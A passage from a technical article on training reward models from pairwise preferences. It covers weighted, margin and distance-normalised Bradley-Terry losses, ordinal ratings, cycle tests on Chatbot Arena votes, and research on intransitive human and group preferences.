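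Weights matter when comparisons conflict. Suppose "much better" has a weight of 3 and "slightly better" a weight of 1. If one rater finds A much better than B and two find B slightly better, A wins 3 to 2, although B has more votes. The same happens across prompts in a network, where a feature that wins a few comparisons by a wide margin can outweigh one that wins many close ones.

The slope of the loss determines how hard training pushes the two scores apart. The table gives the size of this slope for a pair with m = 3.

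| Current gap | Plain | Margin | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

Weights and margins differ most when the score gap is large in either direction. If the model ranks a pair badly wrong, a weight of three triples the correction, but a margin barely changes it. Once the ranking is right and the gap is large, the weighted loss has almost stopped widening the gap, while the margin loss continues to widen it.

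Wang and colleagues partly explain the advantage of weighting with an example, a correct ranking with a gap of 1. The margin loss there is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94, and they suggest that the high margin loss could push the model away from a correct prediction. But the two losses have nearly equal slopes at that gap, and both push it wider. The rows for −3 and 3 explain the advantage better.

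With early stopping, a weight also indirectly affects the size of the gap. A single free gap that reaches 5 after about 150 gradient steps would reach 6.1 in the same number of steps with a weight of 3, and 8.0 with a margin of 3.

The weighted loss does little to fix the scale of the scores. On RewardBench, the scores of the team's best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair. The regression models' scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4. Part of the best model's wider range may come from a final step, which moved the weights about 1.5 times as far from the regression model as training had and raised the benchmark score to 94.1.

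Later results for weighting are less favourable. When Wang and colleagues applied the three losses to DPO, the resulting policies scored about the same on the Arena Hard benchmark (52.8, 52.6 and 52.9). A 2026 study of a different kind of weight used the margin and strength-weighted losses as baselines, and neither consistently beat plain Bradley-Terry.

### NormBT: correcting for the distance between responses

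That study is *When Distance Distracts*, published at ICML 2026. It argues that the plain Bradley-Terry loss already gives pairs unequal weights. The gap is g = w · (h₁ − h₂), where w is the last layer's weight vector and h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. Differentiating the loss with respect to w gives the update length that also appears in Hong and colleagues' diagnosis,

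σ(−g) × |h₁ − h₂|.

The first factor is the model's error on the pair. The second is the distance between the two hidden states, which does not depend on whether the ranking is right.

For the earlier layers, the argument assumes that responses with similar hidden states also react similarly to changes in the weights. Changing a weight in these layers moves both hidden states, and only the difference between the two movements affects the gap. Under the assumption, this difference is at most proportional to |h₁ − h₂|. The whole update then has a length of at most σ(−g) × k × |h₁ − h₂|, where k depends on the network but not on the pair. This is only an upper bound, so the team checked it against measured gradients. The correlation between distance and the sensitivity of the gap to the weights was 0.93 for a Gemma model. For a Llama model, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 later.

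Suppose the model ranks two pairs wrongly, each with a score gap of −1, and the hidden states are 2 apart in one pair and 20 apart in the other. The error factor is 0.73 for both, but the last-layer updates have lengths of 1.5 and 14.6. The close pair might be two programs that differ by one bug, and the distant pair might be a refusal and a full answer to a harmful request.

NormBT, the paper's method, multiplies each pair's loss by

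μ / |h₁ − h₂|,

where μ is a running average of the distance over recent batches. Training treats this weight as a constant, so the network can't lower the loss by moving hidden states apart merely to shrink the weight. If μ is 10, the two pairs get weights of 5 and 0.5, and both updates have a length of 7.3. The running average keeps the typical weight near 1 as the distances change during training. Without it, the RewardBench result for one model fell from 73.6 to 67.8.

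Weight updates of the same size can change the score gaps of different pairs by different amounts. Under the plain loss, a step on w changes the pair's own gap in proportion to the squared distance, so in the example the distant pair's gap moves 100 times as far as the close pair's. NormBT reduces this to 10 times. Making the changes equal would require dividing the plain update by the squared distance.

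Like the strength weight, NormBT does not change the best gap for a pair. It changes how quickly training widens the gap and which pairs have the most influence when they conflict. The two weights can also counteract each other, because raters' strength labels give more weight to pairs whose responses people find very different, while NormBT gives more weight to pairs whose responses the network represents similarly.

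The team trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 80,000 comparisons from each of two data sets, Unified-Feedback and Skywork. They used the plain loss as a baseline on both data sets, and added the margin loss, the strength-weighted loss and label smoothing as baselines on Unified-Feedback. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy.

| Loss | Gemma, Unified-Feedback | Llama, Unified-Feedback | Gemma, Skywork | Llama, Skywork |
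|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 | 80.3 |
| Margin | 71.2 | 74.2 | – | – |
| Weighted by strength | 72.5 | 74.8 | – | – |
| Label smoothing | 70.0 | 74.4 | – | – |
| NormBT | 73.6 | 77.0 | 80.1 | 81.5 |

NormBT improved on the plain loss by 1.2 to 1.7 points in all four settings. More than half of the gain in each setting came from the reasoning questions, where accuracy rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points. Chat accuracy rose by 2.5 points for Gemma on Skywork, and safety accuracy rose by 2.5 points for Llama on Unified-Feedback. In a repeat with five random seeds and 40,000 comparisons, reasoning accuracy rose by 5.2 ± 2.1 points, and the other three categories barely changed. This supports the explanation, because the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest updates under the plain loss.

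NormBT could also do harm on noisier data. Two responses may have similar hidden states because they are near-duplicates, in which case the rater's pick means little and giving the pair more weight amplifies noise. The paper acknowledges this risk and reports that both of its data sets contain few such pairs. Its experiments also used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, while many reward-model developers use AdamW, which rescales the combined update for each model parameter. The relative influence of pairs within a batch would still matter with AdamW, but NormBT's benefit could differ.

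*When Distance Distracts* also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 402 responses. A larger reward model gave higher scores to NormBT's choices than to those of every baseline. Neither this test nor RewardBench depends on the size of the gaps between scores, and the paper reports no reinforcement learning experiments.

### Ratings with a fixed top and bottom

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) bounds the scores by changing the model's output. The language model reads one response and gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, using its ordinary predictions for those digits. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

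P(A over B) = sum over ratings i of P(A gets i) × P(B gets less than i).

The response's score is its average rating. Scores therefore stay between 1 and 9, and no gap can exceed 8, even on separable data.

A unanimous pair also no longer needs the largest possible gap. If the model is certain that A deserves a 6 and B a 5, the predicted probability that A wins is 1 and the loss is zero. Until the model is certain, training moves A's ratings up and B's down, so scores can still cluster near 9 and 1. Equal ratings count for neither response, and the loss treats them as failures. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the nine ratings for both responses, each response has a 44% chance of winning and there is an 11% chance of a tie.

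An extension called region flooding uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to push the scores of responses towards 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively. This gives the scores an absolute meaning, which comparisons alone cannot provide.

In an ablation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing the new loss with Bradley-Terry lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. The paper also compared the methods on role-playing dialogues with a 7-billion-parameter model. Each figure below is the average of four measures of how well a model picks out good and bad responses.

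| Method | Role-play data only | With general comparisons added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal ratings | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal ratings with region flooding | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Ordinal ratings barely outperformed the margin loss, so most of the advantage came from the quality labels. Elsewhere the labels had mixed effects. For the 32-billion-parameter model, region flooding raised accuracy on a benchmark of verifiable answers from 66.1 to 67.3 but lowered the RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9. The paper attributes the mixed results to rough labels, which an AI system produced with only simple manual correction.

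Region flooding also cut the average calibration error on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2%. This test used the same three quality levels as the training labels, so some improvement was to be expected.

### Training on comparisons and ratings together

HelpSteer2-Preference used regression first and Bradley-Terry training second. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train with both objectives at once in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (ICLR 2026). Their network has two output layers on top of shared hidden states, one for a Bradley-Terry score and one for predicted marks on several qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. The loss adds the plain Bradley-Terry loss to the squared error of the marks, and the comparisons and the marks can come from different prompts.

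The regression term bounds only the predicted marks. The Bradley-Terry output has its own weights, so the regression term affects its score gaps only indirectly, through the hidden states. On separable data, the Bradley-Terry loss still falls as those gaps grow. If a developer averages the two outputs, inflated Bradley-Terry scores will dominate the average.

Joint training helped the regression output most. The table gives RewardBench averages.

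| Base model and data | Regression alone | Regression output after joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 |

The Bradley-Terry output of the Gemma model also improved, from 64.2 to 71.0 with the smaller data set and from 68.2 to 72.8 with the larger one. But the jointly trained models were trained on both kinds of data and each baseline on only one, so the extra data may explain much of the gain. The Bradley-Terry baselines also come from an earlier paper, not from new runs.

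Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the two outputs support each other. It states that a response's average predicted mark is at least c times its Bradley-Terry score, minus a constant ε. The theorem assumes hidden-state vectors of limited length, so with finite weights both outputs are bounded and some large enough ε always exists. A high Bradley-Terry score therefore guarantees little about the marks unless ε is small.

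The reinforcement-learning results are more persuasive. The policy was Gemma 2B, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the judge of true quality. With a plain Bradley-Terry reward model, the judge's score rose slowly and then fell while the reward model's own score kept climbing. With the jointly trained model, the judge's score rose throughout training, even when the policy used only the Bradley-Terry output. Since the gaps between that output's scores are unbounded, the improvement probably came from better hidden states rather than smaller scores.

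## Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Margins, weights and penalties change the fitted scores but keep the Bradley-Terry assumption that log-odds add along a chain of comparisons. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tested this assumption on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The votes depart from it by more than chance would produce, but not by much.

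### The cycle test

Write ℓ(A,B) for the log-odds that raters choose A over B, so that ℓ(B,A) = −ℓ(A,B). Some set of scores reproduces the choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. A loop is any chain of compared items that returns to its start, whichever way the majorities point. For three items the condition is

ℓ(A,B) + ℓ(B,C) + ℓ(C,A) = 0.

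If such scores exist, each log-odds in a loop is the difference between two items' scores, so the loop sums to zero. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, we can construct the scores by giving one item a score of zero and every other item the sum of the log-odds along a path of comparisons from the first item to it. The choice of path doesn't matter, because following one path out and another back forms a loop, which sums to zero.

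*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) compares the condition to one for markets, where goods can have a single list of prices only if nobody can profit by trading them around a loop.

When raters have compared every pair, checking the triangles is enough. When some pairs are missing, a longer loop can be inconsistent even if every triangle passes, as Jiang and colleagues illustrate with a loop of six items. If the comparisons contain no loops, the data always pass the test. Singh and Davidov (2026) prove in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that their tests, which measure how far the data lie from the best-fitting scores, have no power in that case. Most reward-model data contain no loops because each response appears in only one comparison. Chatbot Arena data are more useful here because the same models are compared repeatedly.

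### Transitive preferences that fail the test

Preferences can fail the cycle test without containing a cycle. The table adapts an example from *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024). The first row is calculated from scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. Each later row adds an amount k to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A.

| k | A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum around the loop |
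|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 88% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 82% | 82% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 88% | 88% | 73% | 3 |
| 2 | 95% | 95% | 50% | 6 |
| 3 | 98% | 98% | 27% | 9 |

In the first three rows, most raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so the majorities are transitive, but only the first row passes the test. When k = 2, A and C tie. When k is larger, C beats A and the majorities form a cycle.

A test that finds no cycle is therefore much weaker evidence for transitivity than a detected cycle is against it. Transitive majorities are also hard to confirm from a sample. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, notes that the usual tests assume transitivity, so a failure to reject it may only mean that there were too few comparisons. Toyoda's test assumes that transitivity is violated, but so far it requires the same number of comparisons for every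 pair.

### What Bradley-Terry returns when the test fails

The likelihood has a best fit whether or not the log-odds pass the test. As before, the fitted scores make each item's expected wins equal its observed wins. When the log-odds are small, σ(g) is close to 1/2 + g/4, and the condition for item i becomes

sum over opponents j of w(i,j) × [ℓ(i,j) − (s(i) − s(j))] = 0,

where w(i,j) is the share of all comparisons that involve i and j. These are the equations for a weighted least-squares fit of gaps to log-odds. Xing proves that the error in this approximation shrinks with the cube of the largest log-odds.

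The least-squares fit splits each pair's log-odds into the difference in fitted scores plus a remainder, the cyclic part. The equation implies that the cyclic part sums to zero at every item, so an item gains as much from it against some opponents as it loses against others. The cyclic part therefore leaves the win totals unchanged, at least when the log-odds are small. For a fixed schedule, the fitted scores depend only on those totals, so Bradley-Terry discards the cyclic part.

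Jiang and colleagues brought this split, called the Hodge decomposition, to ranking from a branch of geometry. The squared sizes of the two parts add up to the squared size of the whole, so one can state the cyclic part as a percentage. They treat a small cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They also divide the cyclic part into inconsistencies around triangles and around longer loops. If most of it lies in triangles, the order of neighbouring items is doubtful, but the order of items far apart in the ranking can still be sound.

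If raters compare all three pairs equally often, each item in the table above has the same win total with k = 1 as with k = 0. Bradley-Terry therefore fits the same scores (2, 1 and 0) to both rows and predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. With k = 1, A actually beats C 73% of the time.

### A winner in second place

Discarding the cyclic part can also change the ranking. In Xing's example, the log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. These comparisons rank A first, B second and C third.

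The gaps around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, least squares assigns a third of this sum, 5ε/3, to each step as the cyclic part. Subtracting it leaves gaps of −2ε/3 between A and B and 10ε/3 between B and C. With C's score set to zero, A scores 8ε/3 and B scores 10ε/3, so B ranks first.

The exact Bradley-Terry fit also produces the reversal. With ε = 0.4, raters choose A over B and A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which give A only a 47% chance of beating B. B ranks first because its large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Once ε exceeds about 0.63, A's wins are large enough to put it first.

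The ranking also depends on how often raters compare each pair. For small ε, A moves back into first place if raters compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, even though their preferences haven't changed.

Whether B's first place is a mistake depends on what the scores are for. B does have the better chance of beating an opponent drawn at random from the other two. But Xing assumes true values of 2, 1 and 0, and by that standard the fit is wrong even with unlimited data.

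### The Arena votes

Sampling noise alone makes observed log-odds fail the cycle test, so a failure is weak evidence unless noise has been ruled out. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports several cycles in win rates from Arena data. Among eight image generators, for example, B beats D 52% of the time, D beats C 52% of the time, and C beats B 51% of the time. A 52% win rate is two standard errors from an even split only after 2,500 votes on that pair, and the paper does not test whether noise could explain the pattern. In each of its seven data sets, one model beats every other model more often than it loses, so these apparent cycles don't affect first place.

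Xing's analysis does allow for noise. It starts from 57,477 battles between 64 language models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the battles, kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, and then kept the largest group of models that these pairs connect. That left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, or about 200 votes per pair. Xing estimated each pair's log-odds after adding half a vote to each side, as in the pseudo-game scheme with δ = 1/2.

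The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the weighted squared log-odds. To find out how much noise would produce, Xing used a parametric bootstrap:

1. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to the real votes.
2. Simulate new votes from the fitted probabilities, with the same number of votes for each pair as in the real data.
3. Calculate the cyclic share of the simulated votes.
4. Repeat the simulation 2,000 times.

The simulated voters follow Bradley-Terry exactly, so any cyclic part in their votes is noise. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in one simulation in twenty. About 16 of the 2,000 simulations reached the observed 4.2%, which gives the p-value of 0.008.

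A second test compares the Bradley-Terry fit with a model that gives each pair of chatbots its own win probability. Connecting the 32 chatbots takes 31 of the 74 pairs, and each of the other 43 adds an independent loop. If Bradley-Terry were right, the likelihood-ratio statistic would average about 43. The observed value was 70.6, with a bootstrap p-value of 0.007.

The misfit is small. Dividing the same statistic, 70.6, by twice the number of votes and converting to bits gives a loss of 0.0034 bits per comparison. Subtracting the 43 expected from noise before converting leaves about 0.0013 bits. For comparison, the outcome of an evenly matched vote carries one bit. Xing shows that when log-odds are small, the loss in natural units is about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part. By that formula, 0.0013 bits corresponds to a typical cyclic part of about 0.09 in log-odds, which would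 move an even split by about two percentage points.

### How firm the result is

Changing the minimum number of votes per pair did not remove the excess. The p-value was 0.046 with a minimum of 50 votes and 0.008 with a minimum of 200.

The treatment of ties mattered more. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each side, the p-value on the same pairs rose to 0.06, and the excess was no longer significant once Xing also included pairs with few votes. Xing attributes this to many uninformative votes diluting the signal. Dropping ties is defensible, since under Davidson's model the log-odds among decisive votes equal the score gap. But nearly a third of the battles were ties, so a result that depends on how they are counted is not very secure.

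Xing also split the battles by the type of prompt.

| Prompts | Observed cyclic share | Expected from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8.1% | 4.5% |
| Creative writing | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Mathematics | No excess | – |

Each type has too few votes for a powerful test, and even the coding result has a p-value of 0.088.

The cycle test also assumes logistic noise, so votes can violate Bradley-Terry and still fit a ranking on a single scale. Suppose raters follow scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C but answer at random one time in ten, as the 2017 reward predictor assumed. The log-odds are then 0.89 for A over B, 0.89 for B over C and 1.68 for A over C, and the sum around the loop is 0.09 instead of zero. That is 0.03 per pair, so random answers at this rate would explain only part of the Arena misfit. Other departures from the logistic curve could add to it.

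### Uneven attention

Xing proposes that the cyclic part comes from raters who examine some comparisons more closely than others. In this account, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

ℓ(A,B) = η + β × (v(A) − v(B)).

Here v is the value a rater would assign after considering everything relevant, and β is how much attention the comparison gets. The default η covers influences such as the order of the answers or their format. Both β and η can differ from pair to pair. Xing models the formula on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of gathering information, but does not derive it strictly from that theory.

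If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the log-odds are β times the true differences and pass the cycle test. Uneven attention generally makes them fail. In the example with A, B and C, the true values are 2, 1 and 0, and the attention levels are ε for A versus B, ε/2 for A versus C, and 5ε for B versus C. Raters easily see that B is better than C, but they mostly miss the larger difference between A and C.

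A nearly even split can then result from a small difference in value or from a large difference that gets little attention. If two answers differ in value by 0.1 and attention is 1, the log-odds are 0.1 and the better answer wins 52.5% of the time. The result is the same if the answers differ by 2 and attention is 0.05, as might happen when one answer is sound and the other is fluent but has a subtle error that few raters notice. Bradley-Terry gives both pairs a gap of 0.1, and collecting more votes makes the 52.5% estimate more precise without distinguishing the two cases.

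Low attention also makes votes less informative about which answer is better. Suppose a developer knows the size of the difference between two answers and how much attention raters pay, and wants to find the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error. When attention times the difference is 0.1, the developer needs at least 324 votes according to Xing's bound. Halving attention roughly quadruples that minimum.

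Passing the cycle test doesn't rule out such distortions. If raters like a certain format, and this adds a fixed bonus to the score of every answer that uses it, the log-odds still sum to zero around every loop, but the scores measure format as well as quality.

Direct evidence for uneven attention comes from a perception experiment that Xing reanalysed. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the true difference was known. The slope of the log-odds against that difference, which corresponds to β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times carried more. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging bars is very different from judging essays, and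 differences in eyesight or effort would change the slope in the same way as differences in attention.

The Arena votes only weakly support the attention account. Xing interprets the order of the prompt types as the one the account predicts, since code is hard to evaluate. But checking a mathematical argument also takes close attention, and the math prompts showed no excess.

### What pooled votes can hide

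The Arena log-odds combine votes from many people on many prompts. As Xing acknowledges, this pooling can create cycles even when every voter is consistent, so the excess can't be attributed to attention.

Pooling votes can also make a preference look more general than it is. In *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, Luo and Liu (2026) applied the same decomposition to 22,998 other Arena comparisons, keeping votes in different languages separate. They tested whether scores explain more of the results than they would if the winner for each pair of models in each language were random. For eight models in the LLaMA family, scores explained 79.8% of the squared margins, compared with 26.4% expected by chance.

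The winner between oasst-pythia-12b and dolly-v2-12b differed by language, although oasst-pythia-12b won 109 to 55 in the pooled votes. Scores explained 75.8% of the squared margins, against 67.8% expected by chance, but only 7.0% when each language had equal weight. A single Bradley-Terry gap for this pair mostly reflects the languages with the most votes.

The platform also chooses which models to compare. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, describes an algorithm for choosing the pairs, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that Bradley-Terry scores assume unbiased sampling. Xing's 74 pairs are 15% of the 496 possible pairs among 32 models, and the cyclic share could differ among the rest. The bootstrap also treats the number of votes per pair as fixed, which is only approximately right if earlier results influenced later pairings.

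The most important limitation for reward models is that the items in the Arena are whole models, not individual responses. Each win rate averages over many prompts, which could cancel inconsistencies that exist within a single prompt or create inconsistencies that no single prompt has. The cyclic share of 4.2% between models therefore doesn't estimate the share between responses.

### Why a prior cannot recover the cyclic part

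With a Gaussian prior of any strength, the gaps between the fitted scores still sum to zero around every loop, so the fitted log-odds have no cyclic part. In the example with log-odds of ε, ε and 5ε, a prior with the same variance for every item pulls all three scores towards zero but leaves B ahead of A. Pseudo-games, smoothed labels and a larger network also produce no cyclic part, as long as the model still subtracts one score from another. A model that scores pairs directly can keep the cyclic part.

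Votes alone do not reveal the values behind them. Xing shows that any set of true values fits any set of choice probabilities perfectly, given suitable defaults. Log-odds of 0.1 for A over B could come from a true difference of 2 with attention of 0.05 and no default, or from a difference of −1 with attention of 1 and a default of 1.1 in A's favour. In the second case, B is the better answer. The votes are equally probable under both explanations, so any preference between the two would come from the prior over values, attention and defaults. Telling them apart requires other measurements, such as response times, or a change in how people judge, such as giving them more time or help with checking the answers.

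## Inconsistent individuals and groups that disagree

Suppose pooled votes favour A over B, B over C and C over A, each by two to one. A single rater whose true preferences form this cycle could produce these votes by answering wrongly a third of the time. Three equally large groups of raters could also produce them, without anyone making an error or contradicting themselves, if the groups rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB.

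With few votes, carelessness alone can produce a cycle. If a rater has a fixed ranking of three options but answers each pair wrongly with probability e, the three answers form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). That is 9% at an error rate of 10%, and 25% for someone who answers at random. Collecting more votes averages out these errors, but a cycle that comes from real preferences or from disagreement will remain. A developer who knows who cast each vote can fit separate scores to consistent raters who disagree, but this doesn't help with a rater whose own preferences form a cycle.

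### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Amos Tversky (1969) set out to produce cycles in one person's preferences. He suspected that people ignore small differences in an important attribute but not large ones. An employer might hire the more experienced of two applicants if their intelligence test scores are within 3 points, and the higher scorer otherwise. If each applicant in a series scores 3 points higher than the one before and has slightly less experience, this employer prefers each applicant to the next, but the last to the first.

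The main experiment used five gambles, a to e, with the chance of winning rising from 7/24 to 11/24 and the prize falling from $5.00 to $4.00. Cards showed the chance as the shaded part of a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked much alike. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a pre-test, and the eight whose answers suggested a cycle went on to the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair.

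Six of the eight students had majority choices that violated transitivity, and the violation was significant for five under Tversky's test. One student chose gamble a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%. Under Bradley-Terry, those odds multiply to 385 to 1 in favour of a over e, but the student chose a over e only 15% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit to all 200 of the student's choices would hide almost all of this intransitivity. Each gamble won between 37 and 43 of its 80 comparisons, so the fitted scores are nearly equal and the predicted chance of choosing a over e is about 51%.

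A second experiment used profiles of college applicants. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students in the same way, and 31% of their triples of choices were intransitive, compared with the 20% expected from transitive preferences with random variation. None of these students had noticed, and one who was shown the record said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere."

Tversky also proved a more general result, of which ignoring small differences is an extreme case. Suppose people compare two options attribute by attribute and add up the advantages. With three or more attributes, their preferences are certain to be transitive only if each advantage counts in proportion to its size. Someone for whom a doubled advantage counts more than double will have a cycle among some possible options, though perhaps not the ones on offer. People who judge each option as a whole before comparing avoid these cycles.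 Tversky expected people to judge this way more often when they see the options one at a time, roughly as a rater reads two long responses.

### How common true cycles are

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) dispute that Tversky's students had cyclic preferences. They describe an academic who teaches in three buildings and meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to that day's classroom. She has a consistent ranking of the places every day, but over a term she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each.

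If a person always has some transitive ranking, but not always the same one, the choice probabilities must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

Anyone with a consistent ranking who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The first two preferences must occur together at least P(x over y) + P(y over z) − 1 of the time, so P(x over z) must be at least that large. Therefore, P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) cannot exceed 1. Tversky's student breaks this rule for a, d and e, where the total is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. But with 20 choices per pair, sampling noise could easily explain all of this student's violations together (p = 0.34).

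Only one of Tversky's eight selected students violated the rule significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 18 students whom they had not pre-tested, using three sets of gambles. One student violated the rule significantly, in two of the sets. But the rule is lenient, because a person with a truly cyclic preference satisfies it if they err at least a third of the time.

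Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, estimated error rates directly by asking every question twice. If a person errs with probability e each time, independently, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), whichever option the person truly prefers. A 32% rate of changed answers therefore implies an error rate of 20%. They gave Tversky's gambles to 417 students, and a version with prizes a hundred times as large to another 327. Error rates ranged from 6% to 13%, and they estimated from the model that about 5% of the first group and 1% of the second were truly intransitive. Cycles were slightly more common, but still rare, in a follow-up experiment that showed the chances as pie charts instead of numbers.

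More recent work uses response times. People answer more slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when they err most. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) count a preference for x over y as revealed only if, for every time limit, the person chose x within that limit at least as often as y. Their proof assumes that the noise averages zero but doesn't assume a particular distribution, and it allows preferences to vary from day to day.

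They applied the method to data from two existing experiments with lotteries. It revealed every preference for only 21% of the sets of lotteries in one experiment and 54% in the other. Among those sets, 19% and 14%, respectively, formed a true cycle, averaged over participants.

These percentages count sets of lotteries, whereas Birnbaum and Gutierrez counted people, so the two results conflict less sharply than they seem to. A few cycles each from many people could produce the higher figures. The choice of options also matters. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries around a mathematical paradox and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern. Some individuals therefore probably do have truly cyclic preferences, but researchers have mostly found them with options chosen to provoke them. None of these experiments used written responses,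 so the rates don't apply to the raters of language models.

### Consistent raters, cyclic majorities

A group can have cyclic preferences even if nobody in it does. The Marquis de Condorcet described the standard example in 1785. Three raters rank options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

If each rater compares every pair once, the votes form a balanced cycle. Bradley-Terry therefore gives all three options the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although the votes split 67% to 33%. It would give the same scores if the raters had no preferences and flipped coins.

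Disagreement can also distort the scores when the majorities don't form a cycle. Suppose three raters rank the options ABC and two rank them BCA.

| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 3 to 2 |
| A against C | 3 to 2 |
| B against C | 5 to 0 |

A wins both of its majority votes, but Bradley-Terry ranks B first because it ranks options by total wins when every pair is compared equally often. B has 7 wins, A has 6 and C has 2. With C's score fixed at zero, the fitted scores are 1.55 for B and 1.24 for A, which give A a 42% chance of beating B, although 60% of the raters prefer A to B.

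The scores follow the Borda count, a voting rule in which an option gets one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. A gets two points from each of three raters, for a total of 6. B gets one point from each of those three and two from each of the other two, for a total of 7. These totals equal the win totals because a rater who follows a ranking votes for an option once for every option below it.

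Siththaranjan and colleagues drew this connection in 2023. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, and they showed that ordinary preference learning combines the different contexts by Borda count. Here the hidden context is the rater's group, but it could also be the rater's mood or the building where the academic taught that day.

Whether B deserves first place is a matter of judgement. B is nobody's last choice, while two of the five raters put A last. But under the Borda count, adding an unwanted option can change which of two others ranks higher. Without C, A beats B by 3 to 2 and scores 0.41 higher. Adding C, which every rater thinks is worse than B, puts B ahead by 0.31. A developer can therefore change which of two good responses scores higher by changing the poor responses in the data set.

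### When scores can match the majorities

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study when any reward model can match the majorities, meaning that it gives the higher score to the response most raters prefer in each pair. This requirement is much weaker than the cycle test, which also constrains the size of every majority.

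If no pair is tied, scores that agree with every majority preference exist exactly when those preferences contain no cycle. In a cycle, each response would need a higher score than the next, and therefore a higher score than itself. Without a cycle, one response beats all the others in the majority vote. It gets the highest score, and repeating this step with the remaining responses ranks the rest.

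Checking every set of three responses is enough to detect a cycle, because any longer cycle contains three responses that form a cycle themselves. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then the vote between A and C completes a cycle of three whichever of the two wins.

Training won't necessarily find such scores, even when they exist. In the example with five raters, the scores 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C match every majority, but Bradley-Terry puts B first.

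### How likely a cycle is

Liu and colleagues then estimate how often cycles occur. They assume that every rater has a strict ranking of all the responses, and that raters draw their rankings independently. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. With three raters and three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a cycle.

The probability of a cycle grows quickly with the number of responses. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate sets of three, each with its own 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 44%. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.7%. Liu and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of raters of three or more, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as responses are added.

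They extend this to raters who tend to agree. Each response has a positive weight. A rater picks a response for first place with probability proportional to its weight, then picks second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The exponential result still holds if the weights stay between two fixed limits.

Agreement makes a cycle among any particular three responses much rarer, however. The table gives the probability for three raters under this model.

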